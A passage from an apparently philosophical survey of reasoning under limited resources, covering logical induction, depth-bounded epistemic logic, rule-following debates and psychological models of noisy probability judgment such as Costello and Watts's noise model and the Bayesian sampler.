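The logician Haim Gaifman restricted the demand in another way, by applying it only to a limited set of sentences the person is considering. Suppose Anna's set contains the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", and everything she can build from them using "and", "or" and "not". She knows that exactly one of the ten is true, so her credences in them have to add up to 1, and a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. The long calculation that would identify the digit uses sentences outside the set.

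The restriction explains why Anna would be wrong to assign a credence of 0.7 to every digit but not wrong to assign 0.1. Hacking's proposal explains this only if she has noticed that the ten sentences exclude each other. The restriction still allows her to assign 0.91 to one digit and 0.01 to each of the rest. It also leaves no single standard for her beliefs as a whole. If she adds the steps of the calculation to her set, coherent credences may become incoherent, and the restriction includes no rule for which sentences she ought to add.

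### Worlds where logic fails

Another repair adds impossible worlds to epistemic logic. The number 33! − 1 is prime, so no world in which it is composite could exist. But if Anna has not checked whether it is prime, such a world can still be open to her. She then does not know that the number is prime, because knowing this requires it to be prime in every world open to her.

Allowing every impossible world removes all logical structure from knowledge. There would be a world in which "it is snowing and windy" is true but "it is snowing" is false, so Anna could know the first without knowing the second. Excluding worlds that break obvious rules is the natural response, but it brings back omniscience. A proof that 33! − 1 is prime consists entirely of obvious steps, and a world that contains the result of every obvious step from what it already contains also contains the conclusion of every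 proof. One could stop after a hundred steps, but then a person would know everything provable in a hundred steps and might be ignorant of what takes a hundred and one. Actual knowledge has no such boundary, and people overlook some consequences that are only two steps away.

### Limits on thoughts about thoughts

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how deeply a reasoner can nest statements about knowledge. "It is snowing" has depth 0, "Ben knows that it is snowing" has depth 1, and "Anna knows that Ben knows that it is snowing" has depth 2. In this logic, each reasoner also has a depth and can know only statements of that depth or less.

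They apply it to a well-known puzzle. A parent tells several children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The parent then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Suppose only Lena and Max are muddy. Nobody answers the first time. Lena now reasons that if she were clean, Max would have seen no mud and would have known that he was muddy. Since he did not know, she must be muddy too.

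Lena had to think about what Max would know, which takes a depth of 1. With three muddy children, each would have to think about what a second would think about a third. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with *k* muddy children, a child can solve the puzzle only if she has a depth of at least *k* − 1 and knows that she does. She also needs to know enough about the others' depths, since she can't learn anything from Max's silence if he cannot follow the argument.

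In their logic, an announcement such as the parent's uses up some of a reasoner's depth, and a reasoner with too little depth does not take it in. They rejected two simpler versions, one that made reasoners forget everything they knew after an announcement and another that let shallow reasoners pick up information that only deeper ones could have worked out.

A limit on depth fits how people lose track of who knows what about whom, but it removes only a small part of logical omniscience. A reasoner with depth 0 still knows every tautology that does not mention knowledge, and within her depth she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Other logics limit the number of inferences a reasoner can make, the complexity of those inferences, or the number of statements she can believe at once. These limits better reflect the effort of calculation. They describe what a reasoner fails to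 work out, but do not specify what she should expect about a statement before she has worked it out.

### Credences as prices

In their theory of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a credence in a sentence as the price of a share that will be worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is 10 cents, anyone may buy or sell shares in it at that price. The reasoner publishes a new list of prices every day.

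The reasoner also has access to a slow source of proofs. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. A good reasoner should set high prices for sentences that the source will eventually prove and low prices for those it will refute, long before the proofs arrive.

A collection of traders buys and sells at these prices. Each trader is a program that receives the day number and places orders, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The programs must be efficient, meaning that each one's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader need not estimate whether any sentence is true. For example, it might only compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

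To measure a trader's success, the theory asks what its cash and shares would be worth in various worlds. A world here is any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences, even an inconsistent one. On day *n* the plausible worlds are those that propositional logic cannot yet rule out from what the source has proved. A trader exploits the prices if both of these conditions hold:

- There is a fixed sum that its losses never exceed, on any day and in any world plausible on that day.
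- There is no such limit on its gains.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and thereby exploits the prices.

A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in *A* at 20 cents each and ten in *B* at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the source then proves "*A* or *B*", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

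A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe the criterion as ruling out unbounded profits for any efficient trader with a finite tolerance for risk.

The criterion weakens the Dutch book test in a way that suits Anna. A trader whose program contains the 87,653rd digit can make money until the price of that sentence is right, so the price must eventually reach 0 or a dollar. But if each day's question is about a new digit, too far along for any efficient program to work out in time, traders can't exploit a price of 10 cents, though one could make money by selling every day at a constant price of 70 cents.

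### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable procedure meets the criterion, whatever the source of proofs. Their algorithm works as follows each day:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that eventually includes every efficient trader.
2. It makes many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in some plausible world.
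3. It adds up all the orders into those of one combined trader. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for that day could gain at most 2^−*n* dollars in any world.

The last step has to deal with the fact that orders and prices depend on each other. For example, with a single sentence at price *p*, one group of traders might order 2 × (0.9 − *p*) shares and another 0.3 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.7, the first group buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4. These orders cancel, so the combined trader makes no trade and gains nothing.

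With many sentences, the argument uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader wants to buy and lowers it by the number it wants to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this rule, provided that small changes in price never cause sudden jumps in the orders. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds a close enough approximation.

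Without the ban on sudden jumps, there might be no price that balances the traders' orders. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance the orders. Because traders have to change their orders gradually as the price changes, a balance exists, and the price settles very close to 50 cents, though always slightly on the wrong side. This resembles Putnam's construction, in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor considers more likely.

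A short proof shows that the algorithm works. If some efficient trader could exploit the prices, a copy of it with a large enough budget *b* could too. The combined trader would receive a share of 2^(−*k*−*b*) of that copy's gains, and the other copies together could cost it at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would have no limit. But step 4 keeps those gains below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

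### What follows from the criterion

The criterion is only about trading, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges to a fixed value. If the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high, gain 20 cents each time, and never hold more than one share. In the limit, the prices are also coherent. Every theorem has a price of 1, every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and the prices of sentences that the axioms do not settle obey the laws of probability.

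A logical inductor picks up patterns among theorems before their proofs arrive. For any list of theorems that an efficient program can write down, even if the proofs are extremely long, the inductor's credence in the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. This is more interesting than reaching the right answer in the limit, which a program could do by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turned up. That program would end up certain of all the theorems and nothing else.

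For example, imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although nobody can prove this in general. Running it on input *n* takes 10^*n* days, so the sentence "on input 60 the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" will have no proof until day 10^60. If the inductor has learned the pattern by day 60, it already prices this sentence at close to a dollar. Otherwise a trader could buy shares in such sentences for, say, 90 cents, wait for the proofs, collect a dollar for each and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

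The prices of the three sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to about a dollar on day *n*, even if nobody can yet tell which sentence is true. If no efficient method can distinguish the digits in a sequence from random ones, even by using the prices, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which matches the credence that seemed sensible for Anna. This assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits, which seems very likely for sufficiently distant digits of pi, but nobody has proved it.

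Good reasoners should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the sentences to which they give a credence of 0.8 should be true. A logical inductor has this property in the long run if the proportion of true sentences settles down, but it may not settle down. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true or all are false, depending on an unpredictable digit that differs for each group. A credence of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But if the fourth group is true, at least 90 per cent of the 1,111 sentences so far are true, and the credences look much too low. If the fifth group is then false, they look much too high. Since no better credences were available, the fault seems to lie in calibration as a test.

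A logical inductor does not approach certainty that the program will always output 0, 1 or 2, even as confirming cases accumulate, though many people would want it to. The general claim has no proof, so its price stays below some fixed value less than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation of this kind. This caution is reasonable because the next case could always be an exception.

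### How little it guarantees on any particular day

The logical induction criterion places no condition on the prices of any particular day, including the day someone needs an answer. It forbids only unlimited profits, and a trader can make only a limited profit from finitely many bad days. If a logical inductor's prices were replaced with zeros on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, it would still be a logical inductor.

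No program can work out how long to wait for every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, and state a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence was a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was at or below one of these levels after the day stated for it. By Church's result, no program can do that.

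The algorithm is also far too slow to use. With 30 sentences, there are about 10^60 ways to set the prices in whole cents, and the algorithm may need to check a billion worlds for each. By day 30, whole cents may not be precise enough, because the combined trader's possible gain has to be less than a billionth of a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

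*Logical Induction* expresses the hope that its theory will serve, as Solomonoff's did, as a model for methods that people can run. Sterkenburg's doubts about Solomonoff induction as a standard apply here too, since a method can resemble a logical inductor without keeping its guarantees. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve, and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will take. Users also cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

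The main achievement of this work is to show that a single computable method can have sensible credences about unproved sentences, become coherent in the limit and hold accurate beliefs about its own credences, which was not obvious before. The theory gives Anna a reason to think that assigning a credence of 0.1 to a single digit today belongs to a good long-run policy, but it gives her no rule that she could apply.

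### From credences to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to decisions. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent can do every relevant calculation before she chooses, which can lead to contradictions if her surroundings contain a description of her. Suppose another player wins a coin by predicting Anna's move, and Anna wins it by doing the opposite of his prediction. If both could calculate everything, he would predict her move correctly, but she could also work out his prediction and do the opposite.

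In their theory, a rational agent relies on hypotheses instead of complete calculation. Each hypothesis recommends choices and promises rewards. The agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the promised rewards. Suppose that each day Ben can take 30 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some new, very distant digit of pi is even. He doesn't have to compute the digit before choosing. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents on average will pass its tests. One that promises 90 cents will fail, so Ben should stop relying on it but still test it occasionally.

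Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about agents of this kind who play games with each other. Folk theorems usually show that many patterns of behaviour, including cooperation, can be stable as long as each player does at least as well as she could guarantee on her own, so the theory does not predict a single outcome. The theory also requires endless testing, which is reasonable when each mistake costs 30 cents but much less so when a single bad choice could be fatal. Like the logical induction criterion, it does not determine how well an agent does in any finite period.

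### Traders as scientific theories

Richard Ngo has proposed logical induction as a starting point for a formal account of science. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis from the beginning, and each one has to predict all the data. Scientists mostly work with a few theories and put much of their effort into inventing new ones. A theory may also apply only to its own subject. Conservation of energy, for example, does not determine how quickly a radioactive substance decays. Traders in logical induction resemble scientific theories more closely than Solomonoff's hypotheses do. Most traders have not entered the market at any given time, each can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest, and several can succeed at once. The algorithm could handle observations as well as theorems, because its sentences could describe, for instance, the pixels of a camera image.

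Ngo thinks that a trader's wealth could serve as a theory's degree of truth, but sees several obstacles. One is Garber's problem again, because a new trader earns nothing for theorems that the source proved before it entered the market, whereas physicists rightly gave Einstein's theory some credit for Mercury's orbit. Full credit would be too generous, because someone can design a theory to fit what is already known. Solomonoff's method avoids this by giving less weight to longer programs, but scientists have no reliable way to measure how complicated a theory is.

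Scientists also improve old theories, and an improved version inherits much of the credit its predecessor earned. The original algorithm only adds new traders from a fixed list. Ngo suggests letting traders invest in one another or give their wealth to successors, though he is unsure which of these changes would help.

Wealth is also an awkward measure of truth. If a trader with $100 splits its money evenly among ten near-copies of itself, each has only $10 but is no further from the truth than the original. A trader can also grow rich by exploiting a mismatch between two prices, without representing anything about the world. Wealth therefore seems better suited to deciding how much a trader should influence the prices than to measuring how much of its theory is true.

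## Which rules a noisy reasoner is following

Anyone can find the rules a logical inductor follows by reading its program. People have no written program, so philosophers and psychologists have to infer people's rules from what those people believe and how they came to believe it. Mistakes make this difficult. If Ben gives a wrong answer to a question about probability, the answer alone does not show whether he slipped while using a good rule or followed a bad rule perfectly.

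### Conforming and following

David could follow a rule and still break it by confusing two recordings. A person can also conform to a rule without following it. As Boghossian points out in *Epistemic Rules*, anything a person does conforms to infinitely many rules. Someone who reasons by Modus Ponens also conforms to a rule that permits the same conclusions from premises of up to a million words, and the opposite conclusions from longer ones. Nobody follows that rule, but no inference anyone has ever made conflicts with it.

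Saul Kripke made this problem famous in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He invented "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for every sum a person has worked out, but different results for some larger numbers. He asked what makes it true that the person has been adding and not quadding.

In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) describes what following a rule requires beyond conforming to it. Suppose Ben answers an email as soon as it arrives. He is following the rule "answer emails at once" only if he has somehow accepted it and his acceptance both explains his reply and is his reason for replying. If a scientist had secretly programmed Ben's brain to answer emails, his brain might be following the rule, but Ben would not be. A calculator is like Ben's brain in this example, because its program explains its answers but it has no reasons for giving them.

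### Intentions and dispositions

The philosopher Crispin Wright once proposed that to accept a rule is to form a general intention. This works well for Ben's emails. It works less well for epistemic rules, because people usually know what they intend, and philosophers are still arguing about how to state a rule as simple as Observation. Boghossian's main objection is that the account leads to a regress:

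1. Ben intends to answer every email at once.
2. An email arrives, and he notices it.
3. To act on his intention, he has to infer that he should answer this email now.
4. Inferring is itself a case of following a rule. According to the intention account, Ben therefore needs a second intention, about how to apply general instructions to particular cases.
5. To act on the second intention he needs another inference, and so on without end.

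Carroll's regress was about what justifies an inference. Boghossian's regress would prevent Ben from following any rule at all, including a bad one.

The main alternative is that accepting a rule means having a certain disposition, so that Anna accepts Modus Ponens if she tends to draw its conclusion whenever she believes its premises. This avoids the regress, since a disposition can operate without any inference, as when a fragile glass breaks. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Ben tends to forget to carry digits when he is tired, the account seems to imply that his rule is "add, but forget to carry when tired", and that his wrong sums are correct applications of it.

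A defender could count only what Ben would do in ideal conditions, in which he could not make mistakes. Boghossian doubts that such conditions exist. One could define them as the conditions in which Ben applies his rule correctly, but that already assumes which rule is his. Modus Ponens also covers sentences so long that Ben would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to draw conclusions from them. Finally, Ben's acceptance of the rule is supposed to explain his disposition, which it could not do if the two were the same thing.

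Boghossian concludes that people must make sense of following a rule but cannot. He tentatively suggests treating the ability to apply a rule as basic, with no further explanation. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, instead gives up the assumption that a person who infers something must take her premises to support her conclusion. A person who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge can go to the kitchen for those reasons without first judging that they are good reasons. Similarly, Wright proposes that a person infers a conclusion if her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. This stops the regress, but he admits that he cannot explain what it is to act for one reason rather than another.

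Swindlehurst argues in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations* that a person trained to go by signposts reacts to a new one directly, without first interpreting it. But her training covered only a limited number of signposts, so one can still ask which rule she learned. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, thinks that reasoning is not fundamentally rule-following. A person who concludes that Socrates is mortal is thinking about Socrates, whereas Modus Ponens is a rule about what she may believe.

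Psychologists can study implemented rules without settling this dispute, because they need a reasoner to follow rules only in the weaker sense that a calculator does. Suppose a calculator with a weak battery adds 7 and 5 and shows 13. An engineer who opens it finds a circuit for addition and a voltage too low to run it reliably. Whether the low voltage counts as a fault depends on what the calculator is for. But the voltage and the circuit are separate causes, and the engineer can predict that a new battery will correct the answers.

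### Cohen and Stein on human rationality

The best-known evidence that people have bad rules comes from a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. In some versions, more than 80 per cent of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. If so, the participants correctly applied a bad rule rather than making a slip in applying a good one.

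The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments cannot show that ordinary people have bad rules. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics. A speaker's competence is her knowledge of the rules of her language, and her performance is what she actually says, including slips of the tongue. Cohen's argument, in outline, has four steps:

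1. A theory of how people ought to reason must ultimately rest on people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. A theory of people's competence in reasoning is an idealised account of the same intuitions.
3. The two theories therefore cannot conflict, so people's competence contains the right rules.
4. Wrong answers must have other causes, such as inattention, lack of education, or an experimenter who used the wrong standard.

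Edward Stein replied in *Without Good Reason* (1996) that reasoning differs from language. The speakers of a language cannot all be wrong about its grammar, because their competence determines what the grammar is. But people can correct their intuitions about reasoning by studying probability theory, philosophy and psychology, and the principles they end up with may differ from the rules that produced the intuitions.

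Stein's reply seems right. If everyone shared Vic's intuitions, Cohen's first step would make counter-induction the correct way to reason. Cohen's distinction is still useful, because a high rate of wrong answers does not by itself show that people have a bad rule. Costello and Watts showed that even a consistent bias need not come from the rule, because random slips do not always cancel out on average.

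### How random errors produce a bias

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases. Suppose Ben remembers 100 days and wants to know how often it is cloudy. Each memory has a marker that shows whether the day was cloudy, and he counts the markers. He misreads each one with probability *d*, in either direction. If the true proportion is *P*, his estimate will on average be

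(1 − *d*)*P* + *d*(1 − *P*) = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, the result depends on how common the event is:

- If 90 of the 100 days were cloudy, Ben reads 81 of them correctly and wrongly adds 1 of the other 10. His average estimate is 0.82, although *P* is 0.9.
- If 5 of the days were snowy, he reads 4.5 of them correctly on average, but wrongly adds 9.5 of the other 95. His average estimate is 0.14, although *P* is 0.05.

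The errors do not cancel, because when an event is rare, Ben has many more chances to count a day by mistake than to miss one. Estimates therefore move towards one half. Psychologists had long observed this pattern in people and called it conservatism.

The formula also fits a second known bias. When people estimate the probabilities of several mutually exclusive events, the total is usually higher than their estimate of the probability that one of them will happen. In the model, the difference is (*n* − 1)*d* for *n* events, or 0.3 for four events when *d* is 0.1. But if there are only two events and one of them must happen, the model gives an average total of 1, as experiments also find.

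Random errors can produce the conjunction fallacy too. Suppose it snowed on 5 of Ben's 100 days and was both snowy and windy on 4. His estimates average 0.14 for "snowy" and 0.132 for "snowy and windy". Single estimates typically vary by about 0.03, so he will give the higher number to "snowy and windy" nearly two times in five. In the model, this rate cannot exceed one half, far below the 80 per cent for Linda. Costello and Watts reply that people may have misunderstood the question about Linda. Experiments that used bets, or offered "bank teller and not a feminist" as a further option, found rates between 10 and 50 per cent.

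Some cases of the conjunction fallacy are evidence against the explanation that people judge probability by resemblance. People commit the fallacy when they bet on future events, and when they judge how likely it is that Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist. Neither case involves a single person who resembles a description.

### The weather experiments

Probability theory requires that

*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A* or *B*) = 0.

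In the noise model, people's estimates should also satisfy this equation on average. Each estimate adds *d*, and two of them have a plus sign and two a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is (1 − 2*d*) times the true sum, which is 0. The following example again uses *d* = 0.1:

| | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Wind | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Rain and wind | 0.2 | 0.26 |
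| Rain or wind | 0.7 | 0.66 |

All four estimates are biased, but 0.58 + 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.66 is 0.

Costello and Watts tested this with questions about Irish weather, such as how likely a random day is to be cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold" or "cloudy or cold". The first experiment had 83 participants and 12 pairs of weather types. Participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49 per cent of cases, but the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

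The second experiment, with 66 participants and nine pairs, is less clear. The same sum averaged −3.90, and another that should also have been 0 averaged 3.82. Chance alone would rarely produce averages that far from 0 if the 594 values behind each were independent. Costello and Watts emphasise that the combined average was almost exactly 0, but this is because the two errors nearly cancel.

They also calculated four sums that should leave one *d*, such as the estimate for *A*, plus the estimate for "*B* and not *A*", minus the estimate for "*A* or *B*". These averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, which suggests that *d* is about 0.25. That would mean misreading one memory in four, which is hard to call a slip. An event with a probability of 0.05 would get an average estimate of 0.275. Two further sums, which should leave 2*d*, averaged 48.7 and 52.7. But each is algebraically the total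 of two of the first four, so the doubling adds little evidence.

Costello and Watts go too far in claiming that no heuristic, or rule of thumb, could make the biases cancel unless it contained the rules of probability. Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and their colleagues had proposed that people estimate "*A* and *B*" by averaging their estimates for *A* and *B*, with more weight on the lower one, and estimate "*A* or *B*" with more weight on the higher one. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and estimates of 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for wind, "rain and wind" gets 0.4 and "rain or wind" gets 0.5. Subtracting both from the separate estimates for rain and wind, which also add up to 0.9, leaves exactly 0. Yet this is a bad rule, since it makes rain and wind together more probable than wind. Nilsson, Juslin and Anders Winman published a similar objection in 2016.

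The averaging rule alone would produce the fallacy for almost every pair, so Nilsson and his colleagues add random errors that sometimes hide it. Noisier participants should then commit the fallacy less often. Costello and Watts found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.57 between their measure of noise and the fallacy rate. But their measure rises whenever a participant gives a higher estimate to "*A* and *B*" without changing the others, so the measure itself produces some of the correlation. The experiments show that noise could explain these biases, but they don't show that the rule behind people's estimates is probability theory. The model also doesn't cover conditional probabilities, so it doesn't explain why many people would overestimate Ben's chance of having a disease after a positive test.

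### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same averages without any misreading. They propose that people remember or imagine a few cases, an economical substitute for calculation, and then allow for having so few. Suppose someone at a fair wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick. If she imagines one throw and it succeeds, the proportion of successes is 1, but it would be rash to be certain. A Bayesian would start with a prior over the possible probabilities. If the event happens in *M* of *N* imagined cases, her estimate should then be

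(*M* + β)/(*N* + 2β),

where β depends on the prior. With β = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, and one success in one throw gives 2/3.

The average estimate is again (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*, but now *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). With eight imagined cases and β = 1, *d* is 0.1, so the average estimates for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 are again 0.82 and 0.14. In the noise model, many slips cause the movement towards one half, whereas in the sampler the movement is part of a sensible rule and usually makes people more accurate. This is a real case of Kripke's problem, because the same average behaviour fits two different accounts of what people are doing.

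The sampler's estimates are not coherent. From one successful throw, the coconut thrower gives a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and his co-authors accept this incoherence in exchange for accuracy. They add that someone who imagines new cases for each question would almost never be coherent anyway.

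*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports that more coherent judgments also tend to be more accurate, which may seem to conflict with this trade-off. The paper uses the sampler to reconcile the two. One possibility is that people who draw more samples get closer to the true probabilities and also need less correction, so their judgments become both more accurate and more coherent.

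Distinguishing the noise model from the sampler requires more than these averages. With eight cases and β = 1, for example, the sampler can give only the nine estimates 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, while misread memories could produce an estimate of 0. The models also make different predictions about judgments of conditional probability. In two new experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler fitted people's average judgments better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples they assumed people draw.

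Neither formula can explain every error. In both, a more probable event always gets a higher average estimate, at least if people draw the same number of samples for each event. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people expected a novel to contain more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word in the first group is also in the second. Zhu and his co-authors suggest that "-ing" words come to mind more easily, in which case the error would come from which words people sample rather than how they count them.

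### Errors in sensing, inference and choice

Estimates from memory do not show which stage of reasoning produced an error. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, separated three stages. Participants saw a series of tilted striped patterns and decided which category the series came from. Each pattern was weak evidence, so answering well required combining several. An ideal observer would keep a running score for each category, add the evidence from each pattern, and choose the category with the highest score.

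The researchers varied the number of patterns and the number of possible answers. *Noise in Cognition* explains how their model represents random errors at each stage:

| Stage | Where the error enters | How it changes with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The perceived tilt of each pattern | It builds up over the series, and one misperceived tilt affects the scores of all categories together. |
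| Inference | Each category's score, after each pattern | It builds up over the series, separately for each category. |
| Choice | The final comparison of scores | It enters once, however long the series is. |

A series of 16 patterns provides, on average, 16 times as much evidence as one pattern. Errors of choice stay the same size, so they should matter much less in a long series. Independent errors of inference partly cancel out, but their total still grows to about four times its original size, so they remain more important. Changing the number of categories helps to distinguish errors of inference from errors of sensing, since each additional category brings its own errors of inference.

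Drugowitsch and his colleagues found that inference errors caused most of the shortfall from ideal performance. They attributed about two thirds of it to imprecise calculation and the rest to systematic departures from the Bayesian rule. This suggests that people doing this task follow a nearly correct rule and err mostly by calculating imprecisely.

### Wrong models that look like noise

Jeffrey Beck and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012). They held that many of the problems brains face are too complex for exact inference, so brains must approximate, and that much of the variation in people's answers comes from these approximations rather than from internal noise.

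A fixed rule can make a reasoner's answers vary more, even if she applies it without random error. Suppose Anna estimates the temperature from two thermometers with independent errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. The best method gives the first thermometer a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so her estimate has a variance of 0.8. If she wrongly believes that the thermometers are equally good, she takes a simple average, and the variance rises to 1.25. Her arithmetic has no random errors, but an observer who saw only her estimates might conclude that she calculates carelessly.

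Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by giving a person the same evidence twice. A fixed rule should produce the same answer both times, while noise should sometimes change it. This test is imperfect, because a rule may respond to what happened earlier in the experiment. When people predict the next item in a sequence, for example, they give more weight to recent items. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that this could come from a belief that the world keeps changing, or from an attempt to save effort in a world that does not change. Researchers count as noise whatever their model of the rule fails to predict, so a model that includes such effects may lower their estimate of noise.

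Beck's view also makes it harder to call a reasoner irrational. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) discusses addiction and argues that harmful behaviour can result from correct inference that starts from unsuitable prior beliefs. Nora's confidence in her hunches could have the same explanation. Critics of Bayesian psychology have pointed out that a researcher who can choose the priors after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything. Such an explanation therefore needs independent evidence of what the person believed beforehand.

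*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing which rule people follow separately from how precisely they apply it. Researchers would compare models of a Bayesian rule and a heuristic, each with and without imprecise calculation. Only a good fit for the Bayesian model without imprecision would show that people reason optimally. Many earlier studies compared perfect Bayesian reasoning only with heuristics, so they could not detect people who follow the Bayesian rule but calculate imprecisely.

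### Tests of where the errors come from

Researchers can test whether wrong priors cause the errors by giving people the prior. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) asked participants to find a target after an uncertain cue about its location, while showing them how probable each location was. The participants still did worse than an ideal reasoner, so bad memory for the prior could not be the only cause. But they did hardly any worse with complicated priors than with simple ones, whereas complicated priors had caused much more trouble in earlier experiments where people had to learn them from experience. Some of the apparent difficulty with inference in those experiments was therefore probably difficulty learning or remembering the priors.

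In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, 2022), people categorised a sequence of uncertain images. Participants were right 76.9 per cent of the time, whereas an ideal reasoner with the same visual errors would have been right 87.0 per cent. Those visual errors cannot explain the difference, but this comparison alone does not show how much of it comes from noise and how much from a wrong rule.

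People may also have a wrong model of their own reasoning. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people in six experiments to judge the average tilt of a group of striped patterns. When the patterns were faint, participants allowed for the difficulty of seeing them almost as well as an ideal reasoner would. When the patterns were clear but varied widely in tilt, averaging them was harder, and participants did not allow for the additional errors. They were too confident in their answers and neglected what they knew about which answer was more common. A Bayesian model that ignored errors in averaging reproduced this behaviour. Noise and a wrong model both contributed, because participants averaged imprecisely and treated the result as exact.

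## Rules chosen for a limited reasoner

People who average imprecisely do worse than an ideal reasoner, but greater precision would take time and effort that they could use for something else. The ideal rules describe a reasoner with unlimited time, so they don't determine how much thinking is enough. Pollock's theory left the same gap, since it did not settle whether Ben, who suspects that his party and his concert clash, ought to work out the dates. Several theories are meant to fill this gap by specifying which rules would serve a limited reasoner best.

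### Stopping at good enough

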